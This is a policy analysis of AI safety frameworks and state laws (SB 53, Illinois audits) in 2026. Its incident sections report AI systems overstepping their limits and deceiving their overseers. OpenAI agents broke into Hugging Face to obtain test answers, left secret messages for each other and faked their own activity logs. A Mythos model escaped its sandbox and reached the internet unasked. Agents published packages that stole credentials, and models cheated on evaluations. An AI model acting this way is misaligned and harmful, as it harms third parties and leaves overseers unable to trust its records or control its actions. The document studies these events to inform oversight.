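A reader who wants to know whether a company has loosened its framework will usually start with the company's own account of the revision. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much such a reader would miss. Zhu collected the public versions of the same twelve developers' frameworks and every changelog, announcement and marked-up comparison the companies had published. For twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers, Zhu traced each commitment in the older text to its counterpart in the newer one, 710 entries in all.

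Zhu counted a change as material if it altered any of six things: the commitment's scope, its trigger, who is responsible, how strongly it binds (from "will" down to "may"), what the company discloses, or the consequences of a bad result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. The "silent revision rate" is the share of material changes for which the answer is no.

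Four of the pairs belong to xAI, which published no account of its revisions. Zhu counted 392 material changes across the other eight. The companies did not identify 118 of these (30%) at all. For another 134, they named the topic but left out the direction or the substance, and including these raises the share to 64%. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions when it dropped the example of a doubling of the pace ("e.g. 2x") from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

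Zhu also found that 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments, or 75%, weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments, and with these included, weakenings make up slightly less than half of all material changes. Companies failed to fully announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Most of this gap comes from changes that companies mentioned without saying whether they weakened or strengthened the commitment. If these count as announced, the figures fall to 33% and 30%.

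The coding is the study's weak point. Claude models did the first pass and the reliability checks, and their maker, Anthropic, is one of the developers under study. Zhu reviewed the disputed entries, but no other person coded any of them independently. The two models that served as second coders agreed well with Zhu on whether a commitment had weakened, but their agreement on whether a company had announced a change fell below the level that content analysts usually require. The share of changes that went unannounced also depends on how finely one divides a document, and drops from 64% to 49% if Zhu counts whole sections instead of single commitments. The direction of change is therefore better supported than the exact unannounced share.

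### The revisions since January 2026

Five of the largest American developers issued new versions of their main frameworks in the first half of 2026, after SB 53 took effect. The table shows Zhu's counts of material changes.

| Developer | New version | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Company's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | Changelog |
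| Anthropic | Version 3.0, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | Long announcement |
| Meta | Version 2, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | Changelog |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | Changelog |
| xAI | June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | None found |

OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework it had adopted in April 2025, but published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026.

The law seems to have led Microsoft to weaken a commitment in its revised framework. The company used to promise a discussion of possible improvements to the framework every six months. It now promises one at least every twelve months, and explained in its changelog that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The change lowered Microsoft's commitment to the yearly review that California and the European Code require as a minimum.

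Meta rewrote its framework almost entirely and added far more than it removed. It had previously promised not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold and to try to reduce the risk. It will now release such a model if it has strong evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level and withstand attack. Meta stated the change plainly in its changelog, from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

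xAI went from a number to a judgement. Its earlier framework allowed it to deploy a system only if the system lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. That was a feeble standard, but anyone with the result could check it. The June version has instead a general process for deciding whether each "systemic risk" is acceptable with a margin of security, language that closely resembles the European Code's. If Zhu's search missed nothing and these edits were material in SB 53's sense, xAI never published the justification that the Act requires, which is one of the easiest duties in the law to check.

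Anthropic made the largest change to its framework and explained it at the greatest length. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The 2024 version softened that commitment, though Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped the unilateral pause. Under it, Anthropic would delay a highly capable model until it had a strong argument that the catastrophic risk was contained, but only while it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model.

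Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected, so it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the protections it had planned for later models might also be impossible for one company to provide. It argued that defining those protections loosely enough to meet easily would have defeated the purpose of the policy. Instead, it now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals, along with reports every three to six months on the risk from its models, some of which outside experts must review.

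This is far more explanation than SB 53 requires, and Stelling and colleagues cite it as an example of a company changing its framework openly. Even so, Zhu found that the announcement did not reveal 27 of the 86 material changes. One of them removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up comparison showing every edit with each new version, but it didn't for this one.

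Anthropic voluntarily did something close to what its framework had stopped requiring nine months earlier. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. If a framework has no pause commitment, outsiders have to rely on the developer being willing.

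### Do penalties reward vague promises?

Critics of laws like SB 53 argue that penalizing broken promises encourages companies to promise less. The argument is sound as far as it goes, because the expected cost of a clause is the chance that the company will want to depart from it, times the chance that the state can prove it did, times the penalty. Vague wording reduces the first two, and little in SB 53 counters that incentive. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but answer that frameworks exist to provide this kind of accountability.

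Zhu's data do not show companies loosening their commitments faster once the law applied, as they should have if the penalty were the main cause of vagueness. In revisions published before 2026, 78% of changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% in later revisions. Without Anthropic, the share fell from about 75% to 60%. The clearest cases of weakening also predate the law. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. xAI and Google DeepMind replaced "will" with "may" in August and September 2025, when no state could fine them for breaking a framework. Companies evidently had other reasons to avoid firm promises, such as competition, bad publicity and uncertainty about the science.

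The comparison is rough because each side has only six pairs of versions, and one company's rewrite dominates the later group. Companies that expected a law may also have started trimming their frameworks early. SB 53 was before the legislature for most of 2025, so revisions from that summer are not a clean baseline. Unannounced changes became slightly more common after the law took effect, rising from 60% to 67% on the stricter count, but the sample is too small to attribute the increase to the law.

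There is better evidence that companies may be moving their precise promises into documents that are not legally enforceable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still describes the policy as voluntary. The company says it meets the state laws' requirements through public documents that include a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. It is therefore unclear which promises the state can enforce. SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, so the Attorney General could argue that the scaling policy is one, whatever the company calls it. Anthropic would presumably answer that it had published a separate framework to meet the law's requirements and complied with it.

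One clause became vaguer when it moved from the scaling policy to the compliance framework. In version 2.2 of the scaling policy, Anthropic expected its planned security audits to include checks on a sample of its controls and regular attacks by renowned outside experts. Zhu found the nearest surviving text in the compliance framework, where Anthropic states that it regularly tests its security controls and has them "independently reviewed". This is what the critics would predict, but it is one clause, and the company gave no reason for the change. Zhu also found that Anthropic had removed the compliance framework's three earlier versions from the site that hosts it, so outsiders cannot check the changelog against the earlier text.

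A precise promise can influence a company even when it isn't legally binding. One of the nonbinding goals in Anthropic's roadmap was to build an automated system that finds ways around its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met this goal on 6 October 2026, ahead of its target of 1 January 2027, but the company both set the goal and judged whether it had met it. The goal was more specific than most of what the frameworks contain, perhaps because missing it carried no legal penalty.

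SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to need a framework, so it can hardly be much of a reason to follow one. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more, by damaging its standing with customers, investors and staff. That risk existed before the law, and it also encourages companies to write vague frameworks.

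### The case for letting developers write the rules

Defenders of the approach can point out that safety frameworks used to be promises and are now legally binding, which is a real change even where the wording is weak. When xAI released Grok 4 without the documentation it had promised, critics could only complain. A large developer that did the same now would break the law, because SB 53 requires a transparency report whatever the company's framework contains. A company also has to follow the version of its framework in force, including the inconvenient parts. But the gain depends on how many clauses are clear enough to break, and disputes over their meaning have already begun, as in a watchdog's complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model.

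The duty to justify changes in public provides some check on that weakness. After Anthropic published version 3.0, readers noticed that its threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one was ambiguous. It could have meant doubling either researchers' productivity or the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Within six weeks, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace, which is probably harder to double because progress also depends on computing power. The rule became clearer, though perhaps more permissive than some readers had assumed.

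Such readers can only respond to changes they notice, so Zhu wants the law to require a list of every material change, stating whether each makes the framework stricter or looser. The European Code calls for a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, but a company can satisfy both this requirement and California's justification duty with a line about "refining" its thresholds. A full list would take little work, because the company already has both texts, and the developer would remain free to change whatever it liked. A company could bury important edits among trivial ones, so the list would have to separate them. The European AI Office could compare the versions itself, since it already receives each updated framework.

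Developers can't always tell how dangerous their models are, which weakens the argument that they should write the safety frameworks because they know more about the models than any regulator does. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished.

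The threshold for AI-accelerated research has caused similar trouble. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with access to extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after the review, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) points out that the company had written a day earlier that its newest model did not meet the threshold, "though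 this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's whole research programme. But if experts with inside access can disagree about whether a developer has crossed a line it drew itself, a state lawyer will find it very hard to prove that it has.

This uncertainty gives legislators a reason not to write the thresholds themselves, but it doesn't explain the frameworks' other gaps. By Stelling and colleagues' scoring, a company that copied its peers' best provisions would reach only 39% on analysing risk, where the science is young, but 75% on governance, where banks and airlines worked out the methods decades ago. The median company scored 20% on governance. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors in AI risk, which a legislature could require without special knowledge of AI, and eight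 scored zero on having an executive in charge of that risk.

A similar distinction applies to the worry that fixed standards would soon be out of date. Anthropic's first policy called for tests with a safety buffer, so that the company would notice danger before it trained a model with six times as much computing power. A year later, the company conceded that its techniques couldn't predict this with confidence. Had California put the sixfold buffer into a statute, every developer would have had to claim to meet it without being able to show that it did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers' frameworks still differ on basics such as how they define thresholds, how often they test and whether the last resort is to pause development or to delete the model's weights.

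A law can avoid that problem by specifying the form of a developer's commitments but not their content. It could require the developer to state a test, a result and a consequence for each threshold, and let it choose all three and revise them as the science improves. The developer could still choose badly, but officials and the public would know what it had chosen, and a court could tell whether it had kept its commitments. The European Code's measurable tiers come close to this, and New York's rulemaking power probably allows such a requirement.

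## Which incidents and unreleased models must be reported to the state?

Legislators let developers choose most of what goes into their safety frameworks but specified which accidents they must report, called critical safety incidents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that California, New York and Illinois define the term identically. The duty covers every frontier developer, including those below the $500 million revenue threshold.

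California's legislature wanted early warning, and wrote in its findings that timely reports would keep public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The Assembly committee that analysed the bill expected the reports to cover "severe or high-risk events". However, the definition of a reportable incident covers severe events much better than high-risk ones.

### Four kinds of incident

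AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authority, and death or bodily injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

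Stolen weights, catastrophes and loss of control must be reported only once actual harm has occurred. One odd result is that a developer would have to report a model that escaped its control and injured one technician, but not one that escaped and destroyed $900 million worth of a bank's records without injuring anyone, unless the model had also deceived the developer.

If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of an unreleased model, the developer doesn't have to tell California until the theft results in death or injury. By then the thief is running the model on its own hardware, where the developer can't see what it does, so a developer seems unlikely ever to file this report.

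Only the deception category can work as an early warning, because it requires no injury or damage. But an incident must meet several conditions at once to qualify. SB 53 defines neither "deceptive techniques" nor "loss of control".

### What a report has to contain

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, California requires a report within 24 hours, but the developer can make it to any appropriate authority, such as the police. Because the deadlines run from discovery, a developer still debating whether an event meets the definition could argue that it hasn't discovered a critical safety incident yet.

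The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to, and SB 53 gives the office no power to demand a follow-up or a technical investigation. A developer could lawfully leave out all the details that Arnold and Llerena say officials would want after a serious incident, such as how hard the model's containment was to defeat, what instructions and incentives the model had, how long the company took to notice, and whether there had been earlier signs.

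Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the online portal through which both developers and members of the public file reports confidentially. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. Officials may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders will have to rely on an anonymised summary that the office must produce every year from January 2027. The first summary may contain very little, because there are few frontier developers and the definition of an incident is narrow.

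### The Hugging Face case

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability in-house. The agents were trying to get the answers to the test. One of the models was unreleased and more capable than any OpenAI offered the public.

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its models were responsible. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so OpenAI had to report the incident to California only if it met every condition of the deception category.

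**Deception of the developer.** In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this condition was possibly met because the agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But deception by an AI agent is hard to define, especially if it depends on what the agent intended, and one could also say that the agents used every available means to finish the task. The public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

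Later findings largely settle that point. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, investigate within limits the company set, and they reported in late August. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from LawAI, the legal institute where Arnold works, also describes agents that successfully spoofed their own transcripts. Developers monitor agents partly by reading such records, so faking one is a deceptive technique in any ordinary sense. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were not trying to mislead the company itself, but that argument is much weaker than it was in July.

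California's AI law exempts only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exemption more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. As Arnold and Llerena note, OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking on a set task in a controlled environment, and apparently did not plan for an attack on a real company.

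The exemption makes sense because a laboratory that deliberately tempts a model to deceive it would otherwise have to file a report each time the model did. But the exemption can cover one part of a test and not another. KQED describes a researcher who challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from a sealed-off computer and get in touch. The model did so, then also reached the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked for.

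Arnold and Llerena consider **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest condition to meet. An autonomous attack shows that a model could do more damage, but so do most improvements in capability, and a breach that injured no one is far less severe than one that kills 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage.

The opposing argument deserves more weight. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by conduct, and the Hugging Face attack involved two of the three kinds it names: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The attack fell short of the definition only in scale. The falsified logs also matter because a developer that can't trust its records is less likely to stop a worse attack in time.

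The Act does not specify the baseline for measuring an increase in risk. A company that had already concluded that its models could cause such an incident could therefore argue that the incident did not increase the risk. Under that reading, a developer that foresaw the danger more accurately would have a weaker duty to report the incident.

Given the August findings, the case for OpenAI to file a report under the deception category looks fairly strong on the first two conditions and arguable on the third. A company could still reasonably defend a decision not to file.

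### The state's answer

California officials thought that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. He spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings, so he may not have known about the falsified logs. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make AI companies report every security breach to the state.

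The office has a point, because companies suffer security breaches all the time, and an agency that receives a report on each one will struggle to spot the few that matter. California has a separate law that requires companies to disclose data breaches, but it puts the duty on the company that was hacked, and in this case OpenAI's models did the hacking. Critics, who weren't asking for a report on every breach, wanted to know why a developer whose models had attacked another company without instructions did not have to send the state even a brief report.

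Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the reporting thresholds when SB 53 passed. The legislature therefore knew that the duty would not apply to any company at first. Newsom's spokesperson said the law was designed to be updated as threats evolved.

Senator Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local he believed the earlier bill would have covered the attack. He had told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong. The drafts collected by the legislative database LegiPlex partly support his view of SB 1047, which would have required developers to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident" affecting a covered model. Under the bill's final text, such an incident could be a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, or a critical failure of the developer's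 technical controls, even if no deception or injury was involved.

But SB 1047 also required the incident to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, which is close to the hardest condition to meet in SB 53. Wiener is probably right, though OpenAI's lawyers could have made much the same argument about risk. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, makes a different case for the earlier bill, arguing that it would have let the state start work on mandatory audits and required companies to take additional measures to prevent such incidents.

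### Incidents that came out anyway

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own AI systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' production systems. SB 53 did not cover those incidents either, according to Mission Local. The companies disclosed them voluntarily, so the public record depends at least as much on which developers are willing to disclose as on which have had incidents. When KQED reported on the case in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, but other developers may have had them too.

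Voluntary disclosure also depends on a company's continuing goodwill. Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet, which gives every company a reason to disclose less. According to LawAI, Arnold said at an event on the containment failures that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient".

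OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the European Commission's AI Office, but LawAI doubts that the AI Act's wording clearly required it to. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents, but its definition covers only death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the attack, and "property" seems to mean physical objects.

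The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice fill the gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is legally binding. The Act also applies most clearly to models on the European market, and OpenAI says it never intended to release the internal model mainly responsible for the attack. The Act applies more clearly to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, because OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July.

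The European duty did not get every incident reported. OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. A broader definition of a reportable incident probably leads to more reports, but the Hugging Face report is weak evidence of that, because a company has little to lose by telling a regulator about an attack that it is also announcing publicly.

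### Confidential summaries of internal use

Transparency reports cover only models that a developer deploys to others. For unreleased models, California relies mainly on requiring large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. They must do this every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they set and communicate in writing.

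The developer therefore controls much of what the state learns. Its framework must describe how it assesses the risk from internal use, and it must follow that description, so it can't stop assessing. But SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the assessments, and LawAI notes that a developer can limit what the office learns by assessing less thoroughly. No official has to approve the reporting schedule. A company could propose a yearly summary, and the state would have to argue that this was unreasonable.

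The Act doesn't define internal use. The term plainly covers a model that writes code for the company's engineers, but it is less clear whether it covers a model the company is only testing, as OpenAI was in July.

Only officials with a specific need to know may see the summaries, which are exempt from public records requests. This is reasonable, since a candid summary could describe an unreleased product and the weak points in a company's security. But the provision that lets officials pass on incident reports does not mention the summaries, and LawAI concludes that the state has no authority to share them. An official who read that a model had begun to sabotage its developer's research would have no clear right to tell the federal government. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because reports on unreleased models are among the most likely sources of information important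 to national security.

The ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk should apply to the summaries too. A false statement there is less likely to be noticed, however, because researchers and rival companies never see the summaries.

### What a useful summary would include

Neither SB 53 nor the European Code specifies in any detail what a developer should disclose about its internal models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) try to do so in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They focus on models that do "privileged" work, such as writing training code, generating training data or running safety research, and they include models that the public can also use, because a released model can still do damage through its access to the company's own systems.

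They sort the proposed disclosures into four categories and consider what could go wrong with each.

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Main risks of disclosing it |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research ability; share of internal computing they use | Reveals strategy; may push rivals to speed up |
| **Usage** | Tasks the models do; how long they run without human steering; share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | Reveals working methods; may attract criticism |
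| **Safety mitigations** | Monitoring and other safeguards; how the company has stress-tested them; results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Could help an attacker, or the model itself, get around them |
| **Governance** | Prohibited uses; who has access; which behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond | Exposes weak processes; may discourage companies from looking for problems |

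Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of these risks by publishing a general account and giving the details to regulators or trusted outside evaluators. Some of this information is already public. For example, Anthropic has disclosed that its staff reported a fourfold average gain in productivity from its Mythos Preview model, and that it ran a 24-hour alignment test before deploying the model widely inside the company.

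For companies that won't disclose everything, they suggest starting with four items:

- the concerning behaviours the company monitors for, and its planned response to them;
- how far its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models;
- the safeguards in place;
- the proportion of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews, and how.

The last item may be the most useful to an official because it includes a number they can track each quarter. If that number fell from 90% to 20% in a year, the company would be handing the work of building its next model to its current models. Companies also have good reason not to volunteer this information.

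One proposal would require a report whenever a developer's internal use of its models changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Because "significant" is hard to define, the proposal suggests a new report whenever a change undermines the developer's most recent argument that its internal use is safe. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce, but a model can change a great deal in three months. Reports triggered by change would be more informative, but the developer would have to monitor itself, and frequent triggers might encourage rushed reports.

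Charnock and colleagues also concede that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, since a developer could understate what its internal models can do. They still think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later use the written record against them. This argument is more convincing for published documents than for confidential summaries, which few people could compare with anything else. Charnock and colleagues do not estimate how much staff time the reports would take, but they expect most of the work to come in the first round, when a company has to list its internal models and decide who reports on them.

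### Proposals to widen the duty

In August, after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The Attorney General opened an investigation of the company. On 18 September, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), which cites AI agents that worked, at times collectively, to defeat companies' security protocols. According to LawAI, the order directs state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including a definition of critical safety incident that covers loss-of-control cases like the Hugging Face attack. The order also revived parts of SB 1047, including the idea of a "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

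On 18 November, the state announced next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). A December bill, the Assure Act, would extend California's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026).

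LawAI's top recommendation in response to the order is to replace the present definition with a list of events that a developer can observe. A developer would have to report unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model circumventing its controls, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, or damage to critical infrastructure, even if no one was harmed. Under this definition, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack without anyone debating what the agents intended or how much the risk had grown.

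Lower reporting thresholds would produce many more reports. Models often get around restrictions, and Arnold and Llerena quote METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". In one case, a model that METR had asked to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead. A rule that covered every circumvention of a developer's controls might cover much of this behavior, and a small state office could miss a serious case among hundreds of trivial ones. Singer and colleagues' Carnegie study lists the sorting of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

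Arnold and Llerena propose matching reporting requirements to the danger an incident poses. Companies could report most events periodically, in anonymised and aggregated form, and would have to report only the most severe immediately. If a full report would distract engineers from containing an incident, the company could send a short notice first. This would considerably reduce the reporting burden, but in the first hours the developer would still have to decide whether an event was severe.

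A duty to report incidents gives developers a reason not to look for them. LawAI would therefore require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. It would also have them report near misses and anything else they believe bears materially on public safety. LawAI argues that tying this catch-all to the developer's own belief avoids legal uncertainty. That standard would also make the rule very hard to enforce, because the state would have to prove what the developer believed.

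Another recommendation, from LawAI, is to make frontier developers report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including those still in training, instead of only their frontier models. Public data don't show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was trained with more than 10^26 operations. If it wasn't, it doesn't count as a frontier model, and SB 53 would not require a report on anything it did alone. As algorithms improve, more models below that threshold will be dangerous. The broader duty would add little work for a company unless one of its smaller models did something alarming.

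Rulemaking power would let the Office of Emergency Services add new kinds of incident without new legislation. New York's office already has similar power. But companies could not be sure what they would have to report next year, and a broad rule might be challenged in court. There is also little experience to draw on. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and proposals for reporting systems conflicted in design and purpose.

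Investigative power would probably add the most, because a short report mainly raises questions. LawAI wants the office to be able to compel records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts, publish its findings, and order a developer to investigate specific points. Companies would have to keep the evidence for five years. Such inquiries would be expensive and intrusive, and would expose trade secrets to more people. The state would also need expertise it may not have. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to lead on national security, since states often lack the resources and political legitimacy.

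Stronger powers could also make companies warier of reporting. LawAI suggests that Europe consider shielding companies from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation regulators do. A full exemption could let a company escape punishment for reckless testing by promptly reporting the result. LawAI's milder proposal for the AI Office would treat companies that report all their incidents as having acted in good faith, but the regulator could still punish any that had not.

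## Who can check whether a developer's statements are true?

A large frontier developer can apparently comply with SB 53 without letting any outside evaluator assess its models, as long as its transparency reports disclose this. The law also does not assign any official to compare the developer's summaries with its test results.

Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the legislature's August 2026 hearing on the Hugging Face attack that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reports. The law had been in force for seven months and her committee had analysed the bill before it passed, but she evidently still had no way to tell whether developers were complying. She did not accuse any particular company.

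Anyone can check whether a company has a framework on its website and whether a transparency report appeared by launch day. Only someone with access to the company's records can check whether it ran the tests it describes and got the results it reports. Even the list of companies that must comply is uncertain, because SB 53 does not require developers to publish how much computing power they used. In late January, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only xAI and OpenAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Anthropic nevertheless publishes a framework meant to satisfy the same law.

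### Illinois requires a yearly audit

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a possible next phase of regulation, moving from disclosure to verification. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large frontier developer must retain an independent third-party auditor every year. A company could do so late in the first year, so some of the first reports might not appear until 2029.

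The engrossed bill published by the Illinois General Assembly has the auditor examine compliance with "the requirements of this Section". That section covers the framework, the transparency report, the summaries on internal use and the ban on false statements, but the duty to report incidents is in another section. On a literal reading, the auditor would have to check whether the company followed its framework's procedure for identifying incidents, but not whether it reported them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the act. The first auditors may have to decide which reading is right.

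The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior people are in charge of compliance and have real authority. This could be one of the more useful parts of the audit, since Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' frameworks put no executive in charge of AI risk.

The company chooses the auditor and does not need state approval. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that has used outside specialists could therefore qualify. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company pays the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. If the company dislikes the report, it can hire a different auditor the following year.

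The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. The company can restrict note-taking, forbid copies and require the auditor to read the materials on company premises. The engrossed text gives the auditor no express right to question employees or run its own tests on a model.

The audit report must state whether the company "substantially complied" and explain any material deviation. It must also name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the method and the kind of information they reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General.

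The company decides what to redact from a report on its own conduct. Even the Attorney General, on request, gets only the redacted version. The state could presumably obtain the rest in a lawsuit, and the company has to keep the full text for as long as the model is deployed plus five years.

Cooley expects AI audits to examine difficult judgements about model safety and whether safeguards work. Under the Illinois text, the auditor assesses only whether the company has complied with the statute and its own framework. An auditor can report a breach of a precise promise, but if a framework promises mitigations "as appropriate", the auditor can do little more than confirm that someone judged the mitigations appropriate.

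### California regulates auditors without requiring audits

California legislators have tried several times to require audits of AI companies. *SB 813*, a July 2026 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists SB 53 and a law on companion chatbots, earlier versions of which required audits. The legislature removed the requirement from both before passing them. By then, none of the bills had become law with an audit requirement.

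Newsom signed two bills about auditors on 9 September 2026, and neither requires a frontier developer to undergo an audit. SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to take steps to select and regulate "independent verification organizations", bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must convene working groups to help identify standards, and each designated organisation must report yearly to the agency and the legislature. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

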